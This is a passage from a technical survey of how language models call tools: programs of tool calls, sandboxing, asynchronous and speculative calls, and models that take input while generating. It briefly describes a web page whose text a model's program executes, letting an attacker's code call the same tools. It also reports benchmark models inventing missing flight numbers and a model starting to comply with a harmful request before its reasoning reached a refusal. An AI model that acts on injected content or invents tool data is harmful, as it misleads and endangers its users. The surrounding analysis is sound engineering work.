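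A program therefore saves an interruption only where the next call does not need the model's judgment of the last result. The call can still depend on that result if code can process it. In the expenses example, the budget check depends on the totals, but code can compare a total with $5,000. Deciding whether a customer's message is a complaint is hard to do in code. If a task has n successive calls and the model has to judge the results before m of them, direct calling interrupts the model n times and programs interrupt it about m + 1 times. When m is n − 1, programs save no interruptions, but they can still save tokens if the results are long and the model needs only a small part of each.

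Anthropic lists web research as a strong fit for programs, while OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls when each result should influence the model's next decision. Both recommendations can apply to different parts of the same task. A program can send ten queries and discard the irrelevant pages, and the model can then read the rest and choose the next ten queries.

Independent tests support the general idea, with some complications. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with JSON calls for 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL. Programs did as well or better for 11 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%. The other three, all older OpenAI models, lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the characters for a line break into their code instead of an actual line break, which caused syntax errors. Programs also helped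 with very long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call when a task needed 70 or fewer, but it failed every task that needed 100. With programs, it completed those tasks too. Programs used more tokens than JSON calls until a task needed about 26 calls.

Patel and colleagues also report that 13 of the 14 models completed chains of dependent calls in roughly half the time when they used programs. This is weak evidence about real chains. The test's tools only returned their own arguments, so the model had to work out each intermediate value itself. In one example, the program calls a tool for the circumference of a circle, ignores the result and computes the circumference with its own formula. The test also ended as soon as the program did, so the model never spent time reading the output.

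### Sandboxes, timeouts and side effects

Programs written by the model need a place to run unreviewed code, while direct tool calling needs only a harness that can run a few known functions. Anthropic lists sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring among the added requirements. Developers can use a provider's sandbox instead of building one, but tool results can still carry an attack. If the model's program executes text from a web page instead of treating it as data, an attacker's code on that page can run in the sandbox and call the same tools. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) found that the method greatly reduced token use and time in tests on ten MCP servers. It proposes running the code in isolated containers, checking it before it runs and checking its results afterwards.

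Programs also make tool calls harder to approve. With direct calls, a person or a filter can decide by looking at the tool's name and arguments. *DADL* (2026), which describes a language for defining tool libraries, notes that checking a program in advance requires analyzing its code, because the program may assemble its calls as it runs. DADL's runtime therefore limits the running time and the number of calls. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, calls to the developer's own tools still go through the harness, which can refuse any of them. But the harness receives the calls one at a time and may not have information about the rest of the sequence.

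Slow tools cause a different problem. If a result doesn't reach Anthropic's container within about four minutes, the program gets a timeout error, and Claude typically tries the call again. A long test suite would never finish in time. Retrying a payment is worse, because the first attempt may still go through and the customer would then pay twice.

Loops multiply such mistakes. If a model sends 20 reminder emails through direct calls and the first goes to the wrong person, it may catch the error before sending the second. A program with the wrong condition sends all 20 before the model receives any output. If the program crashes after the twelfth email, the model can tell how many were sent only if the program printed its progress. Navid advises developers to let programs call only tools that are safe to run repeatedly. OpenAI recommends using direct calls for anything that changes data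 or needs approval, and designing tools so that repeating a call has no further effect.

Constrained decoding doesn't protect these calls either. It controls the tokens the model samples, but a program computes many of its arguments later, when it runs. Anthropic doesn't support strict tools in programs.

### Results the model never sees

A program has to handle results that its author has not seen. The expenses program works only if `get_expenses` returns a list whose items have `amount`, `category` and `status` fields. Claude could write the program for this format because Navid had described it in the tool's definition, though ordinary function calling doesn't require such a description.

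Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, measured how much descriptions of what tools return matter. Three open-weight models worked through 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, first with direct calls and then with programs. Rai then removed the descriptions and ran the programs again.

| Model | Direct calls, success (%) | Programs with descriptions (%) | Programs without descriptions (%) |
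|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with programs than with direct calls, and the drop is large enough to be convincing. The descriptions made little difference for Qwen. With descriptions, programs used 70 to 90% fewer tokens than direct calls, but part of that reduction came from a search function that replaced the full list of tool definitions. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and tuned them on similar tasks, so the descriptions that real services supply may help less. But the simulated tools answered instantly, and Rai expects the delays of real servers to favor programs even more.

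Even a program that runs correctly can hide a problem in the data. Suppose the accounting system had recorded one engineer's $3,000 flight twice. A model reading the records might detect the duplicate, but the program would add both entries and print a total that looks normal. Keeping data from the model is useful, however, when the data is private. Anthropic describes a program that moves customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet to a sales database without the model receiving them.

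A developer can recover some of the lost oversight by having the program return evidence along with its answer, such as the number of records, any duplicates and a few of the largest items. OpenAI recommends this, and also recommends having the model call a tool directly if nobody knows in advance what the tool's results will look like. The returned evidence reveals only the problems that someone thought to check for. A model can also miss things when it reads everything, as Claude did when it overlooked the $2,424.26.

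## 2026: generating while a tool runs

A program can combine many tool calls into one interruption, but the model still generates nothing until the program ends. Two newer kinds of call use this waiting time. With an asynchronous tool call, the model keeps generating while it waits for the result. A speculative tool call starts before the model generates the call, based on a guess that it will.

In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured the fraction, f, of an agent's run time spent waiting for tools. The last column shows how many times as fast a system would run if it hid all of this waiting, calculated as 1 / (1 − f).

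| Benchmark | Tools | Share of run time | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Simulated database lookups of at least 2 seconds | 16% | 1.19 |
| GAIA | Real web search | 19% | 1.23 |
| BrowseComp | Real web search and page retrieval | 37% | 1.58 |

The first share depends on the delay the researchers chose. On BrowseComp, the median call took 1.19 seconds, but the 95th percentile was 70 seconds, so a few slow calls cause most of the waiting. Faster models make tool calls a larger share of the run time. If everything else in a BrowseComp run took half as long, the tools' share would rise from 37% to 54%.

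### AsyncLM: results as interrupts

*Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) describes AsyncLM, a system in which a tool result can arrive while the model is generating something else. AsyncLM uses special tokens to mark three kinds of block in the token sequence.

| Block | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Model | The function call, with a label if the model will need the result |
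| Interrupt | Serving software | The label and the result |
| Trap | Model | Nothing, it only asks the software to pause |

In the paper's example, a user wants to text nearby florists about their prices for Mother's Day flowers. The model generates a search call with the label "florist". While the search runs, the model generates a second call, which saves the wording of the message to a file. The florists' phone numbers then arrive in an interrupt block with the same label, and the model generates a call to text each number.

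The software adds each interrupt to the end of the sequence. If the model is writing a call, it holds the interrupt back, because a result inserted between two arguments would break the call. The software also prevents the model from sampling the token that opens an interrupt, so the model can't make up a result.

Sometimes everything left to do depends on a pending result. An ordinary end token could also mean that the task is finished, so the model generates a trap instead, and the server stops decoding until the next interrupt. As with an ordinary call, the server has to decide whether to keep the KV cache during the pause.

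Models had not learned from text with such interruptions, so Gim and colleagues created simulated examples. They took recorded tool calls from public benchmarks and worked out which depended on which. They gave each call a random duration between a millisecond and a second, and inserted its result at the point the model's text would have reached when the call finished. In these examples, the model always starts the longest available call first.

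Suppose a model makes two independent calls, each of which takes one second to generate. One tool runs for five seconds and the other for two. Handling the calls one at a time takes 1 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 9 seconds. Parallel calling generates both calls and then runs both tools at once, which takes 2 + 5 = 7 seconds. An asynchronous system can start the five-second tool after the first second and generate the second call while it runs, finishing in 6 seconds. If it started the shorter tool first, it would take 7 seconds, the same as parallel calling.

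| Speedup over one call at a time | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Independent calls, parallel | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Independent calls, asynchronous | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Three multi-step tasks at once, parallel | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Three multi-step tasks at once, asynchronous | 2.4 | 5.4 |

The largest gains over parallel calling, the fairer baseline, are factors of 1.5 and 1.7. The GPT-4o times for asynchronous calls are estimates, because the researchers couldn't change OpenAI's servers. When they imitated interrupts through the public interface, by abandoning a request and starting a new one each time a result arrived, GPT-4o took 1.5 times as long as with parallel calls. The prompts in the timing tests contained the correct calls so that mistakes would not distort the comparison.

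In a separate test of accuracy, the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B made 66.0% of its calls correctly with interrupts and 66.1% without them. When the model had only examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, interrupts reduced its accuracy from 17.3% to 5.5%. GPT-4o, a stronger model, could pick up the new format from examples alone, but the small Llama model needed training.

### OpenAI's async option

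OpenAI released a commercial version with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and describes it in the guide *Async tool calling*. Developers enable it by adding `async: true` to a tool's definition. In the guide's example, a user asks for the weather in Paris and, in the meantime, three essentials for any city trip. The model calls the weather tool and then gives the packing advice, so a single response can contain both the tool call and the advice.

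The developer's harness still runs the tool. When the tool finishes, the harness sends the result in a new request with the `call_id` of the original call. The request's `previous_response_id` refers to the latest response, since the user and the model may have exchanged several messages while the tool was running.

AsyncLM inserts results into a response in progress, but this design holds them until the next request. If the weather result arrives while the model is still listing things to pack, the model can't use it in that list. The harness can save some time by streaming the response and starting the tool as soon as the complete call arrives.

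OpenAI's counterpart to the trap is an ordinary blocking function that the developer defines, which the guide names `wait_for_tasks`. For a comparison of two prices, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The model generates two asynchronous price lookups and gives each a name of its own, called a task handle. The harness starts both.
2. When the model has nothing else to do, it calls `wait_for_tasks` with the two handles.
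3. The harness waits for those two jobs and no others.
4. It sends each price under its original call ID, followed by the status of the wait call, so that both prices are in the context when the model resumes.

The developer has to keep a table that links every handle to its call ID and running job. The table has to last for the whole conversation, because the model might otherwise reuse the handle of a finished task. The developer also has to run the background jobs and return an explicit "no answer" when the user dismisses a tool's question. The option doesn't work with hosted tools or programmatic tool calling.

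Text that the model generates before a result arrives stays in the conversation. If the model guesses the temperature while it waits, the user may read the guess before the harness delivers the real figure. OpenAI's sample instructions therefore tell the model to use the actual result when it arrives and "never invent it."

### Losing track of delayed results

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can manage such delays. It combines 358 checked tasks into 712 sets of two or three unrelated tasks. After each call, the model receives only a notice that the result isn't ready, and can switch to another task until the result arrives. To pass, the model has to make the right calls for every task in the set and leave files and other data in the correct state.

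These are the scores of seven of the 19 models:

| Model | Choice of function (F1) | Single tasks completed (%) | Whole sets completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 67.1 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 62.1 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 60.7 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 86.1 | 56.2 | 28.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 96.1 | 56.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 29.3 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.6 | 17.8 | 2.8 |

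Much of the difficulty reflected in the last column comes from having to get every task right. If GPT-4.1 completed each task with a probability of 67.1%, independently of the others, it would complete 45% of the pairs and 30% of the triples. Its actual score of 38.1% lies between the two. Delays also cause some of the failures, since Shi and colleagues report higher scores when the tools answered at once. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, and none supports OpenAI's async option, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

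Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the previous result had arrived, and some made up the missing arguments. For example, a model asked to find and book a flight might try to book before the search finished, using a plausible but invented flight number. Other models started with the task presented last and neglected the earlier ones, or called a flight-booking tool in the middle of a data-processing task and often failed to recover. Some small models switched between tasks often but still scored poorly because they lost track of which results each task still needed.

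AsyncLM's largest gains and the AsyncTool test both depend on several unrelated tasks, which guarantee that the model has something else to do. A single task may provide much less independent work. A coding agent that has just started a test suite usually needs the outcome before it can choose its next edit. According to Bai and colleagues, only 15 to 25% of tool calls on GAIA and SWE-bench could run in parallel with the preceding call. If the model has u seconds of independent work and the tool takes w seconds, an asynchronous call saves at most the smaller of the two.

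### Starting a call early

A speculative call uses the time before the request instead. Reasoning models often generate for several seconds before they call a tool, and the harness can start a likely call during those seconds. If generation takes g seconds and the tool takes w, the step normally takes g + w. With a correct guess at the start, both run at once and the step takes as long as the slower one. If the guess is right with probability p, the expected saving is

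p · min(g, w)

Take g = 4, w = 6 and p = 0.5. A right guess shortens the step from 10 seconds to 6, while a wrong one leaves it at 10, so the average is 8 seconds. Other values show where the method stops being useful:

| Generation, g (s) | Tool, w (s) | Chance of a right guess, p | Normal time (s) | Average time (s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9 | 10 | 6.4 | 36% |
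| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 60 | 0.5 | 64 | 62 | 3% |

A faster model finishes generating sooner, so less of the tool's running time can overlap with generation. Most of a one-minute test suite's running time can't be overlapped. The formula also leaves out the resources used for guessing and any delay caused by a wrong guess.

*Conveyor* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2024), an early system, obtained some of this overlap without guessing by running a tool on the part of a call that the model had already generated. When the model writes a Python script, for example, Conveyor executes each line as soon as it is complete, so a slow library can load while the model writes the rest. In a script that plots a sine wave, only the last line remained to run when generation ended. Conveyor reduced latency by up to 38.8% on tasks such as code generation, search and planning, but made almost no difference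 for databases and calculators.

SPORK makes real guesses and uses the running model itself to produce them:

1. After the first token of the model's reasoning, the server starts a second stream of generation from the same context. This stream already contains the opening of a tool call, so the model has to generate a call immediately.
2. The second stream reuses the KV cache, which cuts its cost from 1.6 seconds to 0.35.
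3. If every token of the tool's name after the opening quotation mark has a probability of at least 90%, the harness runs the call. Otherwise it tries again after more reasoning.
4. When the main stream reaches its own call, the harness compares the two. It uses the early result only if the name and all the arguments are identical, and otherwise runs the real call as usual.

Qwen3-32B guessed the right tool at the start of its reasoning 74.6 to 99.6% of the time across five benchmarks. The arguments were much harder to guess. On GAIA, they were correct in 7.6% of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% after four fifths of it and 97.5% at the end. The full guess becomes reliable only when little time remains to use it, so the 90% threshold is a compromise between accuracy and remaining time.

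On GAIA, SPORK cut the median task time from 34.7 seconds to 31.2 and the 95th percentile from 131.9 to 108.1, with nearly the same accuracy. The baseline ran its tools in sequence but already used token-level speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. On HotpotQA, where Wikipedia searches take about 0.9 seconds, the 95th percentile improved by a factor of only 1.06. With reasoning turned off, SPORK made the model slower on τ²-bench because the model produced its own call before the guessed call was ready.

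On BrowseComp, the gain fell far short of the ceiling. In a run without the confidence threshold, the early result was usable in 38.8% of turns, where it hid an average of 1.03 seconds of tool time. Averaged over all turns, that is 0.4 seconds out of about 24. Most BrowseComp calls finish too quickly for an early start to matter, and the few slow ones are still running when the reasoning ends.

### Guessing several steps ahead

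A harness can save more time by predicting calls further in advance. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, calculated the maximum savings from 1,921 recorded runs of coding and terminal agents. With a model that takes 1 millisecond per token, perfect prediction could save 25.7% of the total time at one step ahead and 65.2% at five. But the chance of predicting the whole sequence correctly fell from 20.9% for one step to 1.2% for five. Three systems from August and September 2026 deal with this drop in accuracy differently.

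In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, Liu, Kundu and Beerel (2026) let a small model run ahead of the main one in a separate copy of the environment. Their system also has a library of call sequences that recur in earlier runs, such as looking up a customer and then the customer's phone line. If the main model's next call matches the small model's first guess, and the following guesses fit a known sequence, the system accepts all of them at once. This saves generation time as well as tool time, because the main model doesn't generate the calls after the first.

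It also means nothing checks whether the main model would have made those calls. In an audit on held-out tasks, matching against the library alone predicted the next steps correctly in only 34.6% of cases. Additional conditions raised this to 90.4%, and none of the 158 sequences the system accepted changed a task's outcome. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, the number of completed tasks fell from 70 to 68 out of 168.

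*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs predicted tool calls before the main model generates them. One small model predicts the next call, and another predicts what that call will return, so the first can predict the call after it. Each predicted call runs in a copy-on-write sandbox, an isolated environment that shares unchanged files with the original and stores only its own changes. The system records which files each call reads, and uses the result only if the main model generates the same call and none of those files has changed.

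In one of the paper's examples, an agent builds a copy of the chat program Slack. TomasuLLM runs a syntax check on a file early, but the agent then edits that file. The system detects the new version, discards the result and runs the check again. A test that needs a restarted server has to wait for the restart, because until then there is no correct server state to copy.

AOSPEC predicts a slow call several steps ahead without predicting the calls in between. It uses the result if the agent later makes that call and the environment has not changed. It also guesses the output of tools that are already running and lets the main model continue from the guess. When the real output arrives, AOSPEC discards the continuation unless the guess was identical to the output.

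AOSPEC chooses which output to guess by multiplying the probability of each by the time the tool typically takes to produce it. Suppose a test command has a 60% chance of failing after half a second and a 20% chance of passing after a minute. The products are 0.3 seconds and 12 seconds, so AOSPEC guesses that the test will pass, even though failure is more likely. Weighting by time matters because 17% of the calls in the recorded runs accounted for 97% of the tool time.

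| System | Test | Baseline | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPORK | GAIA | Tools run in sequence | 10% at the median, 18% at the 95th percentile |
| Speculative Macro Commit | τ²-bench, telecom tasks | Tools run in sequence | 18.6% |
| | | Speculation one step at a time | 10.2% |
| Speculative Macro Commit | AppWorld | Tools run in sequence | 44.9% |
| | | Speculation one step at a time | 7.6% |
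| TomasuLLM | SWE-bench Verified | Tools run in sequence | About 24% |
| TomasuLLM | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tools run in sequence | About 26% |
| TomasuLLM | SWE-Marathon, very long coding tasks | Tools run in sequence | About 21% |
| AOSPEC | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tools run in sequence | 11.8% to 32.5% |

The figures aren't directly comparable. Speculative Macro Commit used three GPUs while its sequential baseline used one, so its improvements of 7.6% and 10.2% over single-step speculation on the same hardware are better measures of its main idea. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded runs and calculated the model's speed from token counts. Their larger figure is for 1 millisecond per token, which is much faster than most current services, and their smaller figure is for 20 milliseconds. The strongest practical baseline saved 4.3% at the slower speed and 12.2% at the faster one.

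TomasuLLM has the most convincing test because it ran live. It solved 41.7% of SWE-bench tasks, the same share as the sequential agent. On SWE-Marathon, it was 1.27 times as fast as that agent, compared with 1.16 times for the team's own version of PASTE. PASTE is an earlier system that predicts only the next call, and only if that call has no side effects. TomasuLLM's speedup was larger when tools took up more of the run time, averaging 1.07 times for tasks that spent less than 15% of their time in tools and 1.60 times for those that spent more than 40%.

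### Wasted calls

If guesses are right half the time, they add one unnecessary tool call for every two steps. On τ²-bench, with tools that took two seconds to run, SPORK made 154 unused calls over 155 tasks. When a smaller model made the guesses, the number rose to 317 because its arguments matched the main model's less often.

Wrong guesses hardly matter for a local file search, but with a paid search service each one costs money and counts toward any request limit. Guessing also takes computing time. TomasuLLM's two predictors needed about 0.9 times as much GPU time as the main model, and its sandboxes used 56% more processor time than in ordinary runs. An operator could use that GPU capacity to run almost one more agent, so speculation makes sense mainly when someone is waiting for the answer and the hardware would otherwise be idle. Bai and colleagues likewise expect a smaller benefit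 on a busy server, where the guesses compete with other users' requests.

Short calls often aren't worth predicting. In TomasuLLM, preparing a sandbox and checking the result typically takes 1 to 3 seconds, or 8 to 12 if the call needs its own copy of some data. Yu and colleagues estimate that speculation starts to save time once the system can use about a fifth of its predictions, and in their tests it used 42%.

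### Actions that cannot be undone

A wrong guess is harmless only if the harness can remove its effects. SPORK avoids the problem by running a tool early only if a developer has marked it as read-only. On AppWorld, Speculative Macro Commit uses handwritten rules to reject irreversible or unknown calls.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing an action from carrying it out. Its agent starts working while the user is still speaking. If the user says "Text Anna that I'm late" and then "no, text Ben", the agent may already have looked up Anna's number, which does no harm. It may also have generated the call that sends the message, but the harness holds that call until the user has finished speaking and the model has either paused or moved on to a new call. Until then, the model can change or cancel it.

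With OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for voice applications, this method cut the time for personal assistant tasks from 7.6 seconds to 4.4, while accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. Two small models that Hooper and colleagues trained for it ran 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast and lost 1.1 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The method saves time even though it holds back write calls, because the agent has already done the reasoning and the lookups when the user stops speaking.

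Sandboxes extend speculation to tools that change files, but only within the environment they copy.

| Early action | What happens if the guess was wrong |
|---|---|
| Editing files or compiling a program | The system discards the sandbox and its changes |
| Writing to a database inside the sandbox | The same, after the extra cost of copying the data |
| Restarting a server that other steps use | A file sandbox can't contain the effect, so the restart has to wait for the main model |
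| Sending an email or making a payment | Nothing can recall it, so the system has to block it in advance |
| Searching the web | The system discards the result, but the search company has already received the query |

TomasuLLM blocks network messages before they leave the sandbox. It also runs a call in the normal order if it can't trace everything the call reads or changes. In 4,010 checked cases, it never accepted an invalid early result, and it detected all 20 hidden dependencies the team had deliberately added. AOSPEC also leaves out effects it can't isolate.

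A speculative web search can disclose confidential information even though it is read-only. The guessed query may contain a name, such as a customer's or an unreleased product's, that the model would have left out of its final call. A developer who enables speculation therefore has to consider what each tool sends out as well as what it changes.

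## 2025 to 2026: models that take in new input while they generate

An asynchronous call lets a model keep generating while it waits for a result, but the model still has to request that result. Other input arrives without a request, such as a user's interruption, a camera image or a new line in a server's log. Work on models that can take in such input has raised the question of why models have to stop generating to receive it. The cause could be autoregressive generation, the way companies train their models, or the software that runs them. Working systems provide evidence that the
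software and the training are responsible. The argument that autoregressive generation is responsible relies on a design published without test results.

### Several streams in one KV cache

*The KV cache as an agent runtime*, from Yandex Research, attributes much of the problem to software. The KV cache determines which earlier tokens the next token can attend to, and in what order. A server normally keeps one growing sequence, but it could store the tokens in separate blocks and arrange the blocks differently for each of several streams of text, without changing the model's parameters.

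In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of a model on one problem in parallel. Each copy, or worker, can attend to the others' text as soon as they generate it, even in the middle of a sentence. With two workers, each one's context contains the prompt, then the other's text, then its own, so each continues its own text. Models such as QwQ-32B could work like this without extra training.

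According to the poster for *Hogwild! Inference*, two workers together generated 1.8 to 2.0 times as many tokens per second as one, and four generated 3.2 to 3.6 times as many. Decoding leaves much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, so extra workers add little time per step. But if two workers both derive the same result, they don't solve the problem twice as fast.

### One stored block at two positions

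Bob's text has a different position in each worker's context, and the keys in the cache depend on position. Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If ρ(v, i) is the vector v rotated for position i, then

ρ(q, i) · ρ(k, j) = ρ(q, i − j) · k

because rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product. Only the distance i − j matters. The server can therefore store every block as if it began at position 0. For each new token, it rotates the query once per block and leaves the stored keys alone.

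In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) use this identity to let one model reason and answer at the same time. Their system, AsyncReasoning, keeps the prompt, reasoning and answer in separate blocks. Suppose these hold 4, 3 and 2 tokens, and each position adds 20° of rotation. The newest token in either stream is at position 8, counting from 0. The table shows that token's attention to the second reasoning token, with q and k both set to (1, 0) for simplicity.

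| | Answer stream | Reasoning stream |
|---|---|---|
| Order of blocks | Prompt, reasoning, answer | Prompt, answer, reasoning |
| Position of the second reasoning token | 5 | 7 |
| Ordinary score | cos(160° − 100°) = 0.50 | cos(160° − 140°) = 0.94 |
| Distance from the newest token to the start of the reasoning | 4 positions, or 80° | 2 positions, or 40° |
| Rotation of the stored key | 20° | 20° |
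| Score with the stored key | cos(80° − 20°) = 0.50 | cos(40° − 20°) = 0.94 |

The same stored key gives the correct score in both streams. A real model applies this to many pairs of numbers in each vector, with a different angle for each pair.

Many newer open-weight models replace some attention layers with linear attention, which has no stored keys to rotate. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, extend the method to these layers. Linear attention summarizes all earlier tokens in a state S of fixed size, and the effect of a whole block on this state comes down to one multiplication and one addition:

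S_after = S_before · A + B

The server stores A and B for each block and applies them in the order a stream needs. With plain numbers instead of matrices, suppose one block halves the state and adds 2, and another multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 1. Starting from 10, applying the blocks in that order gives 6.6, and the reverse order gives 6.5.

These methods correct the order of the blocks but not their content. Because each cache entry also depends on the tokens before it, two streams that write at once produce a combined cache that no ordinary run would produce. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues acknowledge this and report that models can use such a cache anyway. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports less success with giving the caches of parallel workers to a model that combines their results. Correcting the positions and adjusting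 the entries was not enough, so the researchers also trained the model that read them.

### What AsyncReasoning gains and loses

AsyncReasoning has to keep the answer from getting ahead of the reasoning. After each paragraph of reasoning, or after 20 tokens if that comes sooner, the software asks the model whether its reasoning so far is enough for the next part of the answer. It compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and pauses the answer if "no" is more likely. It then hides the question from the model so that the check doesn't affect the reasoning.

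The team connected the system to a speech synthesizer and measured delay as the total silence a listener would hear. They report that the first visible token arrived up to 80 times sooner and that total delay was up to 12 times shorter. Both figures match the results for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, where the first token came after 4.2 seconds instead of 346.5. Total delay is a better measure than time to first token, because an answer can open by restating the question, which requires no reasoning.

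| Test | Model | Accuracy, reasoning first (%) | Accuracy, AsyncReasoning (%) | Accuracy, little or no reasoning (%) | Delay, reasoning first (s) | Delay, AsyncReasoning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 79 | 76 | 72 | 347 | 29 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 94 | 94 | 84 | 650 | 102 |
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 77 | 66 | 51 | 327 | 167 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Qwen3-14B | 63 | 55 | 57 | 896 | 150 |
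| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Qwen3-8B | 85 | 26 | 26 | 744 | 0.7 |

The loss of accuracy thus ranges from zero to the entire benefit of reasoning. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B started its answer at once and never paused, so the reasoning came too late to help. Larger models usually did better, but the paper gives conflicting results for Qwen3-32B on these puzzles. Accuracy drops from 71% to 68% in the main results and from 85% to 66% in the appendix.

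When a model starts answering before it finishes reasoning, the answer can also include something that its later reasoning contradicts. In one safety test, the model began to comply with a harmful request before its reasoning had reached a refusal.

Another experiment more closely resembles a tool result arriving during generation. It used 500 mathematics problems, each split into two parts, with the second part supplying missing information or correcting an error. The model started on the first part, and the software inserted the second after a set number of steps. AsyncReasoning skips the usual recomputation of everything after the insertion and places the new text in all three blocks, where later tokens can attend to it.

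When the second part of the problem came early, accuracy was close to that of a model given the whole problem from the start, but it fell the later the second part came. Given only the first part, the model solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The inserted text was a user's clarification, but a server could insert a search result in the same way.

### Training a model on continuous input

In *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that interaction has to be part of the model. Most commercial voice systems use a separate program to detect when the user has stopped speaking. That program is much less capable than the model and can't handle a request such as "interrupt when I say something wrong." The company predicts that if the model learns such abilities directly, they will improve with larger models and more training data.

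The company trained TML-Interaction-Small from scratch. The model has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. It divides time into micro-turns, in each of which it processes 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and generates 200 milliseconds of output. Silence and overlapping speech are part of the sequence, so the model can learn when to speak. The server keeps the sequence in GPU memory and appends each new chunk, so it performs an append prefill about five times a second.

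A second model runs in the background for longer reasoning and tool use. It receives the whole conversation and sends back results as it produces them. The interaction model then works them into the conversation at a suitable moment. The background model may well stop generating while it waits for a tool, as other agents do, but the interaction model can keep talking to the user. During a ten-second search, it goes through about 50 micro-turns.

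| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, more reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before its turn to speak (s) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.94 |
| Handling interruptions and background speech (score) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Spoken tasks with tools, first attempt (%) | 68.0 with background model | 52.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |
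| Following instructions in conversation (%) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 36.1 |
| Reasoning about spoken questions (%) | 75.7, or 96.5 with background model | 71.8 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Questions about live video (%) | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 56.1 |

Most of these results come from the company's own runs, and the competing models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier. The interaction model's clearest advantage is in timing, but it needed the background model to match the others on reasoning. The Gemini model also answered after 0.57 seconds when set to minimal reasoning, so the lead in speed depends on the reasoning setting. Thinking Machines Lab also says that long sessions fill the context quickly and that its larger models were too slow for this use.

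The comparison doesn't show that this kind of training is necessary. In the same post, the company wrote that no existing model could meaningfully perform its tests of reacting to video without a spoken cue. One of these tests was an adapted version of ProactiveVideoQA, in which a model has to answer a question when the video first reveals the answer. A model that stays silent throughout scores 25 out of 100.

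By September, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues had tried the original, text-based version of this test with AsyncLLM, their software for running several streams at once (different from the AsyncLM system described earlier). Qwen3.5-9B scored 54 without any training for the task, compared with 43 for Mage-VL, a model trained for streaming video. Software alone can therefore make a model react to video at roughly the right time. The test did not measure whether this also works for speech, which takes time to produce and can overlap with the user's speech.

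### A generator that can revise its text

Cao (2026) argues in *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* that running a tool in parallel changes when the work happens but not how the model represents its need for information. If a result contradicts a paragraph an autoregressive model has already written, the model can only add a correction. If the model needs a changing source throughout a long answer, it has to keep calling the tool.

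Diffusion language models generate differently. They start with a sequence of masked positions and fill in many of them at once over repeated passes. Some can also reopen positions they have already filled, so a new result could change several parts of a draft. Cao's design divides the model's working state into three channels:

- The **fact channel** holds values that the model can read but not change.
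- The **thought channel** holds vectors for hypotheses, plans and information needs, each with a measure of uncertainty and links to its sources.
- The **display channel** holds the draft of the answer.

In Cao's example, a user asks for a comparison of two systems with exact latency figures. When the thought channel begins to represent a need for the first system's figure, the software starts reading the documentation before the model has written a complete call. Meanwhile, the model drafts the parts that don't depend on the figure. The documentation gives 37 milliseconds, so the model fills it in and reopens a sentence that had assumed a lower figure.

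The connection to the source, which Cao calls a persistent binding, lasts as long as the need. The model can use the stored figure again on later passes without another tool call, and the software reads the source again only if it has changed. To decide what to reopen, each part i of the thought channel has a value τᵢ for how freely the model may revise it:

τᵢ(new) = clip( τᵢ + λ_open · conflict − λ_close · support )

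The clip keeps the value within its allowed range. With both λ at 0.5, a conflict of 0.8 would raise a nearly settled τ from 0.1 to 0.5, and support of 0.6 would lower a τ of 0.4 to 0.1. These numbers are invented examples, since Cao reports no experiments. The design covers only tools that read data.

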